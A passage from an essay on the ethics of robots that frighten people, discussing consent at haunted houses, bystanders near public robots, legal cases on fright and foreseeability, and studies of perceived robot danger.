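*Playing With Fear* (Andersen et al., 2020) studied 110 visitors, aged 12 to 57, at a commercial haunted house in Denmark. Zombies and other monsters suddenly appeared or charged at people in its nearly 50 rooms. The visitors wore heart-rate monitors, and cameras filmed them at the most frightening points. Afterwards they rated how scared they had been at each encounter and how much they had enjoyed it.

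Haunted house visitors who were moderately scared had more fun than those who were barely scared or very scared. Heart monitors showed a similar pattern. Larger swings in heart rate went with more fear, but enjoyment was greatest when small-scale fluctuations in it were moderate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Haunted House Researchers Investigate Playing with Fear* adds that the line between fun and unpleasantness varies from person to person.

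Everyone in the study had chosen to go in, so it can't show how much having a choice contributed to their enjoyment. Researchers would need to compare them with people who met the zombies without warning, which an ethics committee would probably object to. One possible explanation for the enjoyment, given in *The role of excitement and enjoyment*, is that fear raises arousal, which people enjoy if they judge it desirable. If so, consent might help by letting people treat a pounding heart as part of the fun, whereas the woman in Macau had good reason to treat hers as a sign of trouble.

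PsyPost's *The benefits of frightening activities depend on what you do afterward* describes later research on what people get out of being scared together. It covers five studies over three Halloween seasons at an attraction in Florida, the first of which surveyed 986 people as they came out. In a later study, about 45% agreed that the experience had brought them closer to the member of their group they were least close to, and about 64% said it had brought the whole group closer. These are people's impressions just after a thrill. The researchers also tried to measure closeness before and after the visit, but at first the initial scores were too high to rise much, presumably because many of the companions were already close.

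A fright that people chose can still have bad effects. *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?* mentions an analysis of 530 papers that students wrote about their experiences of horror films. About 46% reported disturbed sleep and 75% reported anxiety. The students could choose which film to write about and probably picked the ones that had upset them most, so the figures are weak evidence about the average film. Still, a week of bad sleep is a small setback to a person's interests, whether or not she chose to see the film.

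### What makes the ticket valid

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, valid consent in medicine requires that patients be adequately informed, act voluntarily and have the capacity to decide. Consent also has a scope, meaning the range of acts it permits, and people can withdraw it.

Suppose a haunted house uses robots instead of actors. To consent, visitors need to know that machines will chase them, how intense the frights are and whether anything will touch them, but not how the motors work. If the company hides that its robots grab people, it cannot rely on visitors' consent to being grabbed. Thomson holds that poor information or a lack of good alternatives invalidates consent only if the person who receives the consent is at fault for it. So if a visitor goes in because his friend told him it was a puppet show, he may have a complaint against the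 friend but not against the company.

The scope of consent is easier to settle when visitors can choose how scary the experience will be. Aarhus University reports that Dystopia, a haunted house in Vejle, Denmark, offers three levels of scariness. Someone who picks the mildest has not consented to the scariest. Chadha's *Conditional Consent* distinguishes limits of this kind from conditions on whether a person consents at all. If a visitor says she will go in only if her sister comes too, and the staff send the sister away, the visitor has not consented to even the mildest fright.

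### The fake exit in Balboa Park

In October 2011, Scott Griffin bought a ticket to The Haunted Trail, an outdoor attraction in San Diego where actors jumped out at visitors with fake weapons. At the end he walked through a fake exit, a gap in a fence, and stood on a road with his friends, laughing about how much fun it had been. A man then started a petrol chainsaw, from which the company had removed the chain, and came at him. Griffin testified that he backed away, asked the man to stop, and then ran. He fell and injured his wrist.

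In *Griffin v. The Haunted Hotel, Inc.* (2015), a visitor sued for negligence and assault, and lost. The California Court of Appeal applied primary assumption of risk, a doctrine under which the operator of a recreational activity has no duty to remove risks inherent in the activity. Visitors to a haunted house may take fright, run and fall, and the company could not prevent this without making the place less scary. It still had a duty not to increase the risk unreasonably, but the road was well lit and even. About 250,000 people had visited in 14 years, and nobody who had fallen during the final scare in the previous three years had reported an injury.

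The judges said that this doctrine does not depend on what the visitor consented to or expected, so the ruling does not settle the scope of Griffin's consent. In *The Scope of Consent*, Dougherty (2021) argues that scope depends on certain evidence about how to interpret what the person agreed to. Some of the evidence here favours the company. The ticket promised "high impact scares", a recording told visitors that the creatures would chase them, and the company's website showed chainsaws. Griffin did not remember the recording and admitted he had not been paying attention. That hardly helps him, since people who ignore a clear explanation have still had the chance to make an informed choice.

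Other evidence favours Griffin. The company designed the gap to convince visitors that the show was over, and it convinced him. His lawyers distinguished "fun" fear from "scary" fear. The judges thought the difference irrelevant to the company's duty, but it seems relevant to consent. Griffin had paid to be scared by people he knew were acting, and by his own account he now thought a stranger was attacking him. But false endings are a familiar trick in horror. The company named this one after the film *Carrie*, and a Louisiana court had ruled for a haunted house with a similar exit in 1997.

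Griffin had probably agreed to the first moments of the chase, but it is much harder to say that he agreed to what happened after he asked the man to stop. A company representative testified that when a visitor stands still and says "stop", the actor moves on to scare somebody else. According to Griffin, he did say it and the man kept coming. If that is true, the man carried on without Griffin's consent, even though the company broke no legal duty. People also shout "stop" when they are enjoying themselves, a problem that could be solved by agreeing on a word nobody would scream by accident.

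### Agreeing to a surprise

*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that people who consent must understand what they are authorising. A haunted house visitor who knew where every zombie was hiding would meet this requirement but have little reason to go in. It may therefore seem that nobody can give informed consent to a surprise.

The solution is that people consent to an act under a description, which can be fairly general. A diner who tells the chef "surprise me" does not know what will arrive, but has agreed to eat something from that kitchen. Similarly, visitors can agree that robots will jump out at them during the next half hour. They can decide whether they want this without knowing when it will happen, as long as they know what sort of thing to expect, how bad it could get and how to make it stop, and this information probably won't keep them from being startled.

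A fake exit is a harder case for this solution because it misleads people about where the frights end. Someone who agreed to be scared inside a building may think a man with a chainsaw outside is a real threat and call the police. The company could avoid the problem by telling visitors at the start that the show might continue after it seemed to be over. Visitors would then have agreed to be fooled about which exit was real.

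### People who happen to be there

None of this helps much with people on the street. The organisers of the workshop *The Forgotten in HRI* (2020) complained that researchers in human-robot interaction had concentrated on people who use robots deliberately. They called everyone else "incidentally copresent persons". Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) quote a plainer definition, people who "happen to be there".

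A pedestrian might be thought to consent to robots by walking where they operate. Simons separates four things that lawyers call consent, and it helps to try each of them on the street case:

- Actual consent is a real willingness to permit something, which others can sometimes infer from what a person does. A patient who comes for a check-up is willing to let the doctor examine her. But the woman in the street was walking along looking at her phone, which shows nothing about her attitude to robots.
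- Apparent consent exists when someone reasonably but mistakenly thinks a person is willing. The operator had no reason to think the woman had agreed to anything.
- Presumed consent covers people who have not agreed but would if asked. According to Sarathy and colleagues, it usually requires that the act be minor and customary, like tapping a stranger on the shoulder to ask for directions.
- Implied-in-law consent can apply even if the person objects. In an example from Sarathy and colleagues, a police officer makes a driver wait in his car at the scene of an accident.

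Presumed consent is the most promising kind. Most pedestrians would probably let a robot roll past if asked, but few would agree to have one stop close behind them. Sarathy and colleagues cite research in which people generally preferred robots to approach from the front. A company also shouldn't be able to rely on a custom it created by sending out so many robots that people gave up objecting. Implied-in-law consent is consent in name only. When an act is justified despite a person's objections, it would be clearer to state the justification without mentioning consent.

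A sign can inform people, but reading it is not the same as agreeing. Silence sometimes counts as agreement, as in Simons's example of a meeting's chair who proposes a date and asks if anyone objects. Objecting there takes a few words, whereas a pedestrian who objects to a sign on her own street has to find another way home. A sign outside a robot exhibition is closer to the chair's question, because people can choose not to enter. In either place, the sign doesn't inform someone who misses it while looking at her phone.

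People who gather round a robot to film it have consented to more than someone who stays near it because her bus stops there. They know about the robot and can leave, so they have little reason to complain if it waves at them, but they have not agreed to be chased. The person waiting for her bus may have agreed to nothing. Sarathy and colleagues describe a taxi passenger who says nothing while the driver takes her through a part of town she associates with past trauma. The driver might have a legal defence, but he ought to notice signs of distress, such as her shutting her eyes.

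When a human attendant accompanies a robot, bystanders can tell that person they don't want to encounter it. *What's That Robot Doing Here?* tested whether signs of human control, such as a leash, changed how people saw four-legged robots. In interviews, people seemed to like having another person present, but the questionnaires showed few statistically significant differences between the conditions. People could also like having an attendant there without agreeing to meet the robot.

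Researchers who study these encounters rarely ask for consent in advance. Bu, Bremers and colleagues (2024), in *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces*, describe 20 hours with two robotic trash barrels in New York plazas, steered by hidden operators. They avoided posters because these might have kept people away or attracted people who came only for the robots. They asked people who had interacted with the robots for consent afterwards, but did not ask passers-by. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025), also about trash barrel robots, explains that the researchers considered those passing encounters trivial. *Walking with Robots* (2026), about cleaning robots already in use at an airport, notes that asking everyone who walks through a public space is not feasible in practice.

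All this is reasonable for recordings and interviews, which people can refuse afterwards, but nobody can consent to the encounter itself after it has happened. If the trash barrels wronged no one, it was because they were harmless and fairly easy to avoid, not because people consented. At one temporary site, a traffic island with a subway entrance in the middle, people did complain that the robots put them at risk. The researchers obtained written permission from the organisation that managed the study location, but it could hardly consent for everyone using the subway.

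### The worker beside the arm

The factory worker does have a contract, and perhaps accepted the robot arm along with the job. Whether that consent is valid depends largely on how free the worker was to refuse. Simmons (1998) holds in *Consent* that binding consent cannot come from coercion, undue influence, exploitation or an unfair bargaining advantage.

Thomson's test is more lenient towards employers. If the factory is the only one in town, the worker has poor alternatives, but the consent stands if the employer is not to blame for that. Simmons's list would exclude the consent if the employer used the shortage of jobs to impose conditions that nobody with a choice would accept. Simmons's view is more plausible here. If a worker asks for a $100 screen, is told that plenty of people would like the job, and stays, this shows only that the worker would rather be startled than unemployed.

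A worker who does not know the arm's reach may think they have accepted a risk of being hit when there is none, and a short explanation would spare them some of the fear. If the employer installed the arm two years after hiring a worker, the worker's original agreement probably did not cover it. Even a worker who freely took the job to work beside the arm is less able to withdraw than a visitor to a haunted house, who can usually leave within minutes and loses only the price of a ticket.

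### Children and people with dementia

Sarathy and colleagues note that the law treats children, people with mental disorders and intoxicated people as lacking the capacity to consent. The Haunted Trail advised against bringing children under ten. It also told its actors not to chase children and to keep away from anyone crying.

Yet adults often frighten children harmlessly. Mathias Clasen, who co-directs the Recreational Fear Lab at Aarhus University, says in Inverse's *Can Watching Scary Movies Make You Less Scared IRL?* that even peekaboo with babies is a form of recreational fear. A baby cannot agree to peekaboo, but an adult can watch its face and stop when it stops laughing. For very mild frights, this attention seems to serve the same purpose as consent between adults. A robot that cannot tell laughter from crying is not equipped to play the game by itself.

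When patients lack capacity, medical rules often accept a relative's decision or the patient's earlier instructions. A daughter might therefore agree to a robot that brings her father his medicine in a care home. But if he has dementia, he may forget the robot between visits and be as alarmed on the thirtieth visit as on the first. Her permission may mean that the home does not wrong him, but it does not reduce his fear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a patient's "no" often counts even when the patient could not give a valid "yes". If he shrinks from the robot or pushes it away, the staff have a reason to send it out of the room, even though his daughter agreed to it.

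### Experiments that frighten people

Ethical rules limit what scientists can do to frighten people in a laboratory, so researchers at the California Institute of Technology used a haunted house instead. The paper *Pandora's Box* describes how 156 people went through its 17 rooms in small groups, facing a pretend suffocation, a speeding car and a firing squad, while wristbands measured electrical changes in their skin caused by sweat. Before entering, they rated the fear they expected on a scale from 1 to 10, and afterwards they rated the fear they had felt. Those two ratings could also serve as a check on consent, because someone who expected a 3 and experienced a 9 had agreed to something much milder than what they got.

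A robotics laboratory can likewise tell volunteers that a machine may surprise them during the session. That is enough for consent, but it puts the volunteers on their guard, unlike ordinary pedestrians. Researchers who want to study how unsuspecting people react cannot ask them first, so they need an ethics board to waive the usual rules. The board at Cornell University waived parts of informed consent for the trash barrel study because it found that the risk was minimal, that the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and that the waiver would not adversely affect people's rights and welfare.

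The last of these findings is difficult to make for research on fright, because it assumes an answer to whether people have a right not to be frightened. It was easy enough to make about a rubbish bin that rolls across a plaza in full view. A board should find it much harder to make about a study that sent humanoid robots up behind pedestrians to measure their startle responses.

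## Real danger, reasonable fear and foreseeability

Pedestrians on a delivery route have not consented to encountering the robot, so a company whose robot frightens one of them needs another defence. It might argue that the robot was harmless, that the pedestrian had no good reason to be afraid, or that nobody could have foreseen her reaction. Any one of these claims can be true when the other two are false.

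The industrial arm shows that real danger, reasonable fear and foreseeability don't always occur together. In the original case, the arm always stops short of the worker, but a fault could let it swing further. In the table, whether each worker's fear is reasonable depends on what the worker knew at the time. The table omits startle because a reflex is neither reasonable nor unreasonable.

| What happens | Could the arm hit the worker? | Is the fear reasonable? | Could the designer foresee it? |
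|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has told a new worker where the arm stops | No | Yes | Yes |
| An experienced worker knows where it stops but is still afraid | No | No | Yes |
| Lightning makes the arm jerk towards the worker, though it still stops short | No | Yes | No |
| A brake that the maker knew might wear out lets the arm swing too far | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A hidden crack lets the arm swing too far, but the worker fears it only because of a horoscope | Yes | No | No |

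A dangerous robot arm may also frighten nobody. *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (Molan, McCurry and colleagues, 2025) warns that perceived and actual danger do not match perfectly. It mentions that crash rates rise among new drivers who learn to handle skids, possibly because the training makes them feel safe enough to take more risks. Painting a factory's robot arms in soothing colours might likewise make workers feel calm enough to stand too close.

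### Is a risk of harm itself a harm?

Suppose the arm's brake has worn out, so each swing has a small chance of hitting the worker. The worker doesn't know this, and by luck the arm never touches them. Philosophers call this a pure risk, because the harm never happens and the person doesn't know about the danger. If the risk itself harmed the worker, dangerous robots would harm people in a way that robots that are only alarming do not.

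Several philosophers have argued that exposing someone to a risk of injury harms them even if no injury follows. In *Is Risk a Harm?*, Finkelstein (2003) argues that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks. We would rather not face a chance of injury, so anyone who exposes us to one frustrates that preference and leaves us worse off. John Oberdiek appeals to autonomy. He argues that people need enough safe options to plan their own lives, and that someone who lays a trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even if nobody steps in it.

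In *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, Placani (2017) argues more narrowly that someone who imposes a risk without consent and with the intention of causing harm can deny the victim's moral status, and so set back the victim's interest in dignity. The claim covers only such risks, so it doesn't apply to a worn brake or an ordinary delivery robot, where nobody means to injure anyone.

In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe says that all three adopt Feinberg's definition of harm, and objects that a risk cannot interfere with anyone's interests. Suppose Beth secretly aims a six-shooter at Adam. She believes that one chamber holds a bullet, but she has loaded a blank by mistake. The one in six chance of killing him exists only in her mind, so it cannot have set back his interests. Rowe uses this case against Oberdiek, who measures a risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have.

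Finkelstein means objective risks, which exist whatever anyone believes. To examine these, Rowe imagines a lottery machine with twenty balls that fires a gun at Adam if it draws number 13. There is no risk before Beth turns the machine on, and none once it has drawn a ball. While the balls are tumbling, a perfect predictor might know that number 13 would not come up. A guardian of Adam's interests who knew this would pay nothing to remove the risk, so the risk doesn't seem to make Adam worse off.

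Real guardians never have such predictions, and without one they would pay a great deal to stop the machine. But their willingness to pay shows only that people have good reason to prevent risks, which nobody denies. Rowe adds that if the harm depends on what people cannot predict, the risk is subjective again. The appeal to dignity has a different problem. Beth insults Adam just as much when she fires a blank she thinks is a bullet, so the insult does not come from any real chance that he will be shot.

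Oberdiek's proposal is more convincing about risks that last. If a fleet's brakes are unreliable, the footpath is no longer a safe way home, whether or not anyone has noticed. Oberdiek thinks an unnoticed risk affects a person's "normative life", even if it has no effect on their body or experience. A reviewer on Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss recent scholarship, was not persuaded that risk reduces autonomy in this way. It is indeed hard to see what a woman loses if she walks home along that footpath every evening, never worries and is never hit. She would lose something if she heard about the brakes and started taking a longer route, but she would lose just as much if what she heard was false.

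Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, reaches a similar conclusion using the counterfactual comparative account. In Bowen's example, a housemate plays one round of Russian roulette with a woman while she is asleep. If she finds out in the morning, she may be terrified, and she may buy a lock or move out. Bowen accepts that these effects could harm her, but they follow from the risk and might never have happened.

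Bowen defends the appeal to preferences against a common objection. Critics have argued that if harm depends on people's actual desires, a risk does not harm someone who doesn't mind it, and that if harm depends on what people would want with full information, the risk disappears, because a fully informed person knows what will happen. Bowen replies that the first point merely restates the view that well-being depends on desires, and that the second is mistaken because people could know every relevant fact beforehand without knowing the outcome. Even so, Bowen concludes that risk is harmful in few cases at most, and that its moral importance must therefore come from something else.

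### Does danger make a fright worse?

Two workers are each as frightened as the woman on the invented walk. One is beside a safe robot arm, and the other is beside an arm with a worn brake. On the counterfactual account, their frights are equally harmful. If risk were also a harm, the second worker would suffer that harm too, but would have suffered it even if calm.

The workers may fare differently once they learn the truth. The first might laugh about it, while the second might lie awake thinking about what could have happened. But these later effects depend on what the workers believe. If the first worker wrongly believed that the arm had nearly killed them, they might lie awake too.

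Real danger can even make a fright less bad overall. If fear makes the second worker step back just before the brake fails, it saves them from an injury, just as the fright in the earlier example saved the woman from the falling sign. Fear of a harmless arm has no such benefit. A company that defends its robots by saying they were perfectly safe is therefore admitting that the fear protected no one.

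Danger changes the second worker's complaint. An employer who carelessly leaves a worn brake in place wrongs everyone within reach of the arm, including those who are not afraid. Fright is poor evidence of this wrong, since people fear safe machines and trust dangerous ones. Inspecting the brake would provide much better evidence.

Negligence law makes it hard to sue over danger alone. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2022) describes the case of Michael Buckley, an American railway pipe fitter whose employer negligently exposed him to asbestos for three years. He had no symptoms, so he sued over his fear of cancer and the cost of medical check-ups. The US Supreme Court rejected both claims. Adar and Perry would let people sue over an unreasonable and foreseeable risk that has not yet caused harm, and ask a court to order the defendant to stop. The worker beside the worn brake could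 then have it replaced without presenting the danger as an emotional injury. This seems a better way to deal with dangerous robots than judging them by how frightened people were.

### The light switch

Designers often defend themselves by saying they could not have known. Thomson discusses the strongest version of this excuse. B comes home at nine every evening and turns on his hallway light. One evening, through coincidences nobody could have predicted, turning it on causes a small lightning flash in the house next door, which badly burns A.

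B is not at fault, but A's burn is plainly a harm. It sets back A's interest in his health, and he would have been better off if B had left the light alone. Neither fact depends on what B could have known. The same is true of frights. Suppose a delivery robot stops at a kerb as it should, and sunlight glances off its lid into a pet shop, where a parrot shrieks and frightens a customer. Nobody should blame the company, but the customer is just as frightened. Any theory that counts a fright of this size as a harm must count this one too.

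Thomson goes further and holds that B infringed a claim of A's. She uses "ought" objectively, so what B ought to do depends on what will happen, not on what he believes. Just before nine, B ought not to touch the switch, because turning on the light will burn A. Thomson thinks it would be weird to tell B that he will violate A's right if we tell him something we know and he doesn't, but not if we keep quiet. Also, if B knew about the flash and turned on the light anyway, he would certainly infringe a claim. Thomson does not see how A could have a claim against B's culpably burning him without having a claim against B's burning him at all. B's fault is still relevant to whether he owes A compensation.

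The opposing view is that we wrong people only if we could have foreseen endangering them. Its most famous statement is Judge Benjamin Cardozo's opinion in a 1928 New York case, which *‘I didn’t know it was you’* (Lewinsohn, 2024) examines in detail. A railway guard pushed a passenger onto a moving train and knocked a package out of the passenger's hands. The package contained fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing far away on the platform. Cardozo ruled that the guard might have wronged the passenger but had not wronged Palsgraf, because he could not have foreseen any danger to someone standing where she was.

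Lewinsohn's formulation of Cardozo's rule requires that a person be able to foresee an appreciable risk. The theoretical possibility that turning on a desk lamp will electrocute a neighbour is not enough, so B would not have wronged A under this rule either. This verdict is closer to how most people talk, but Thomson could answer that people deny B wronged A only because they can see he is not to blame.

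Even on Cardozo's view, foreseeability determines who has been wronged, not who has been harmed. Nobody doubted that the explosion had injured Palsgraf. Foreseeability would determine both only if harm were defined to include wrongdoing, as in Cohen's definition. Under that definition and Cardozo's rule together, A's burn would be a mere hurt, even though it would be no less severe.

Lewinsohn doubts that any independent theory of rights can support Cardozo's rule. On this view, social and institutional practices of holding people accountable determine who counts as a victim. A society can therefore choose, to some extent, which unforeseen frights a robot company must answer for, but those frights are just as unpleasant if the company isn't held accountable.

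### The flies in the water bottle

On 21 November 2001, Waddah Mustapha and his wife were replacing the bottle on their water dispenser in Windsor, Ontario, when they saw a dead fly and part of another inside the sealed new bottle. According to the Canadian legal magazine LawNow, she vomited immediately, and he felt sick and had abdominal pain. Nobody drank from the bottle, but the family had been buying water from the same company, Culligan, for 15 years, believing it was healthier than the city's, and Mustapha could not stop thinking about what they might already have drunk.

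TheCourt.ca's *Mustapha v. Culligan of Canada Ltd* (2008) quotes the trial judge's description of what followed. Mustapha pictured flies walking on animal feces and then getting into his supposedly pure water. His worst thought was of his wife sterilising a bottle for their baby and then filling it with formula made from that water. He had nightmares, slept about four hours a night and became argumentative. A hairdresser with several salons, he lost clients as his mood and skills declined. Doctors diagnosed a major depressive disorder with phobia and anxiety.

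The trial judge called the reaction "objectively bizarre" but thought it clearly foreseeable that flies in drinking water would cause some degree of nervous shock. He awarded Mustapha $341,774.58: $80,000 in general damages, $24,174.58 for particular expenses and $237,600 for lost business. Ontario's Court of Appeal overturned the award, and Mustapha appealed.

Mustapha lost in the Supreme Court of Canada (*Mustapha v. Culligan of Canada Ltd*, 2008). The court accepted that Culligan owed its customers a duty of care, that it had breached this duty by letting flies into the bottle, and that the flies had caused him a genuine illness. But he had not shown that a person of ordinary fortitude, meaning normal resilience, would foreseeably have suffered serious injury from seeing them. The court held that extreme reactions are "imaginable but not reasonably foreseeable". His claim for breach of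 contract failed for a similar reason, because neither side could have had such an illness in mind when they made their agreement.

Mustapha's illness was far worse than a fright, but his case shows that a court can accept that a company's carelessness harmed someone and still refuse compensation. LawNow explains that there is an exception when the defendant knows someone is unusually sensitive, because an unusual injury to that person may then be foreseeable. Culligan had no such knowledge about Mustapha.

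### Thin skulls and an older woman at night

A much older rule seems to favour people like Mustapha. Under the thin-skull rule, a defendant who wrongfully injures someone must pay for the whole injury, even if an unusual weakness made it far worse than anyone expected. If a careless cyclist knocks down a man with brittle bones and the man breaks six of them, the cyclist must pay for all six fractures, even if most people would only have been bruised.

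The two rules apply at different stages. A court first asks whether a person of ordinary fortitude would have suffered a mental injury. If so, the Supreme Court of Canada held, the defendant must pay for the claimant's whole injury, even if an ordinary person would have suffered less. If the flies would have made an ordinary customer seriously ill for a month, Culligan would have had to pay for all of Mustapha's illness, however long it lasted. He got nothing because, as Ogilvy Renault's *Supreme Court of Canada Denies Recovery in Fly in the Bottle Case* reports, the experts agreed that his reaction was "highly unusual" and "very individual".

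A small difference in whether an ordinary person would have fallen ill can therefore decide whether a claimant recovers full damages or nothing. TheCourt.ca also calls the court's distinction unhelpful and predicts that judges will have trouble reconciling it with the statement that the law treats mental and physical injuries alike.

Suppose a humanoid robot comes up behind a 78-year-old woman who is walking home alone at night, and she suffers a depressive disorder that lasts a year. If an ordinary person would have jumped and then recovered, she can't claim for the disorder, although it is a harm on any plausible theory. If the robot chased her for ten minutes, so that an ordinary person might well have developed a disorder, the company must pay for all of hers, including any part due to her age or an earlier illness.

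Now suppose the robot startles her and she falls and breaks her hip. Anyone might fall if startled that way, so the company cannot escape liability by pointing out that a younger woman would only have bruised herself. The law protects her physical frailty more than her psychological vulnerability, though she would still have to show that the company had been careless.

Much depends on whom we imagine in her place. A person of ordinary fortitude would also be alone in the dark, because that is part of the situation. It is less clear whether her age is part of the situation or a personal weakness. A company that sends robots down a residential street should expect them to meet older people, so the earlier objection to discounting older people's reactions applies here. Her private history is different because the company could not be expected to know it, unless she had already complained about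 the robot and told the company about that history.

### What makes robots frightening

Existing research partly determines what a designer can foresee. In *Safe Spot*, Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues (2024) tested two postures for Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. In the dominant posture, it trotted on straight legs with its arm raised. In the submissive posture, it crawled on bent legs with its arm tucked in. It moved at no more than half a metre a second in both. Each of 21 people met the robot 32 times, 16 times head-on in a corridor 1.2 metres wide and 16 times where two paths crossed.

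On a five-point scale, people rated the submissive robot safer than the dominant one, at 3.5 against 3.2. They also felt safer when their path crossed the robot's than when they met it head-on, again at 3.5 against 3.2. Eleven people had a worse impression of the dominant robot, and some called it scary or intimidating. One person preferred it because the submissive robot's crouch looked like an animal about to pounce. Posture made no significant difference to how much room people gave the robot or who reached the crossing first, so a company that only recorded people's movements could have missed the difference in how they felt.

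Molan and colleagues developed a more detailed way to measure such feelings. First, 340 people answered 22 questions after watching one of four videos, including one of a huge robotic arm that turns a passenger upside down. The answers fell into four groups: emotions such as nervousness, the likelihood of injury, how menacing the robot seemed, and how alert the viewer would be. The final scale has three questions from each group. When people ranked three robots by danger, the scale predicted their rankings better than an older, widely used measure of perceived safety.

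In the last experiment, 21 people stood and watched Spot take a screwdriver from a board, walk towards them and drop it about a metre in front of them. It walked at 0.5 metres a second in one trial and 2 in the other. On a six-point scale, the average danger rating was 2.09 for the slow robot and 2.37 for the fast one. The difference is small, but it appeared even though the researchers had told everyone in advance how the robot would avoid hitting them, and somebody stood ready with an emergency stop. Explaining that a robot is safe evidently does not remove all the effect of its speed, so a safety leaflet may not be enough to calm the worker beside the arm.

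A total score on this scale combines questions about being nervous with questions about expecting an injury. Someone can be nervous without expecting an injury, so the ethics of fright needs to treat the two separately. Researchers could report each group of questions separately, as Molan and colleagues suggest.

In the most recent study, *Robots in the City*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 18 images of three streets in Seoul, by day and at midnight, with a delivery robot, a humanoid or no robot. They showed 25 people pairs of these images and asked which looked safer.

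| Comparison | Chosen by day | Chosen at night |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot over an empty street | 51% | 68% |
| Humanoid over an empty street | 19% | 37% |

"Empty" here means only that no robot was present. People preferred the delivery robot to the humanoid in about three quarters of direct comparisons. Some respondents said a robot would make a dark street feel safer, though a designer might have expected darkness to make every robot more alarming. Others disagreed, including a woman in her twenties who wrote that meeting a humanoid at night would be very scary. The instructions may have made respondents view the humanoid more favorably by describing it as a robot that patrols for security and assists pedestrians, a description the woman in Macau did not have.

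Jang and colleagues also gave the task to two AI models, each simulating 500 invented residents of South Korea. Both models chose the delivery robot over the empty street much less often when simulating older people. In one model, the share fell from 54% for the youngest group to 26% for the oldest. None of the human respondents was over 60, so we can't tell whether the models were right about older people such as the woman of 78. The models were wrong about some other things. When the simulated residents were matched to the respondents by age and gender, the share choosing the humanoid over an empty street rose in one model from 8% by day to 65% at night, a far bigger change than among the humans.

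None of these studies was designed to give anyone a real fright, such as by having a robot appear behind them, and two of the samples had only 21 people. The results give designers reason to expect that speed, a tall posture and a humanlike shape will make some people uneasy, but they don't show how often a robot will startle a stranger, which a company could learn from its own records.

### When the rate is predictable

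The imaginary fleet from earlier causes about 60 frights a day. The company can't predict whether it will frighten Ann on Tuesday, and any one meeting is unlikely to cause a fright. But if the meetings are independent, the day's total will usually fall between 45 and 75, and the chance of a day with no frights is about e<sup>−60</sup>, or one in 10<sup>26</sup>.

The company can foresee that its robots will frighten somebody, even if it could not have foreseen that the person would be Ann, so this is no answer to her complaint. Similarly, the organisers of a lottery can be sure that somebody will win, although each ticket will almost certainly lose. Lewinsohn shows that Cardozo's own rule already allows for this. Negligence law identifies the people in danger by a property they share, such as being in a certain building at noon, and someone who creates an unreasonable risk there owes a duty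 to whoever turns up. That duty covers Bertha even if nobody could have known she would be there. Lewinsohn states the rule for physical damage, but the reasoning also applies to frights, since Ann belongs to a class the company knows about, the people its robots approach from behind.

A company can foresee that it will frighten people and still not be at fault, because Cardozo's rule applies only to unreasonable risks. Even after taking every sensible precaution, the company may correctly predict that 20 people a day will be startled. It can then defend itself by citing its precautions, but it can't claim that the frights were unforeseeable.

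Predictable rates also raise a difficulty for the decision in Mustapha's case. TheCourt.ca's *In flies, psychological injury and remoteness of damages* (2008) criticizes the judges for not distinguishing what a reasonable person can foresee from what a large company can. Suppose one robot encounter in ten million causes a lasting mental disorder. A person with one robot could sensibly ignore that risk, but the fleet has 21.9 million encounters a year, so its owner should expect about two such illnesses annually. These illnesses would be as predictable as many ordinary business costs, yet the victims would recover no damages if people of ordinary fortitude would have stayed well.

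Foreseeability alone therefore cannot justify the requirement of ordinary fortitude, at least for large companies. A better justification is that people should not have to arrange everything they do around the most vulnerable stranger they might meet. This reasonably limits what a man walking his dog owes to passers-by. The justification is weaker for a company that profits from millions of encounters and could spread the cost of two illnesses across all its deliveries, at a few cents a parcel.

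## What designers and operators owe

The delivery company might owe compensation to people who fall ill, and it might also have a duty to run its robots in a way that frightens fewer people. How much effort it should make depends partly on whether a fright is a harm, an offense or a wrong.

### Duties under each verdict

If a fright is a harm, designers should include it in their risk assessment, along with cuts, burns and collisions. Engineers estimate a risk from the harm's likelihood and severity. In the imaginary fleet, one meeting in a thousand frightens someone, and a slight jump lowers that person's well-being by 6 units, so the expected loss is 0.006 units a meeting. The company can compare this loss with the cost of a precaution only if it counts frights as well as collisions.

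If a fright is an offense, the company should weigh it against the value of the robot's task and consider whether the robot could do the task somewhere else. Carrying medicine to a clinic can justify more frights than advertising a restaurant, which a robot could do just as well in an open square. The company may also give less weight to frights that people can easily avoid, such as those in an exhibition hall, which it could not do if the frights were harms.

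If a fright wrongs someone without harming them, adding up gains and losses leaves out that wrong. An operator who drives a robot up behind strangers for fun should stop, even if they all laugh about it afterwards. He also owes them an apology, as the man who read his sister's diary owes her one. On Thomson's view, an operator can infringe someone's claim not to be startled without being at fault. He then has no fault to admit, but he can still say he is sorry it happened and explain what he will change.

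These verdicts differ mainly on expensive measures, such as fitting a sensor only to prevent frights, or paying everyone who jumps. They are the same for many cheaper measures because a fright can cause an injury. Suppose one slight jump in 10,000 makes somebody fall and break a hip, a loss of 288,000 units on the earlier estimate. Each jump then carries an expected loss of 28.8 units from falls, plus 6 from the jump itself. Someone who thinks the jump itself doesn't matter still has to count 28.8 of the 34.8 units, and so should accept most of the same precautions.

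The figure of one in 10,000 is invented, but any chance of a fall above one in 48,000 would outweigh the jump itself. Among frail people, the chance could be much higher. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) reports that caregivers, therapists and relatives worried about residents falling on their way to a therapy room. It warns that any unexpected fright could endanger the residents' physical safety.

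Several duties therefore hold whether a fright is a harm, an offense or a wrong:

- Find out how often the robots frighten people, and where.
- Take precautions that cost little.
- Do not frighten people on purpose unless they have agreed to it.
- When someone is frightened, stop making it worse and check whether they need help.
- If the same fright keeps happening, change something.

### How safety standards define harm

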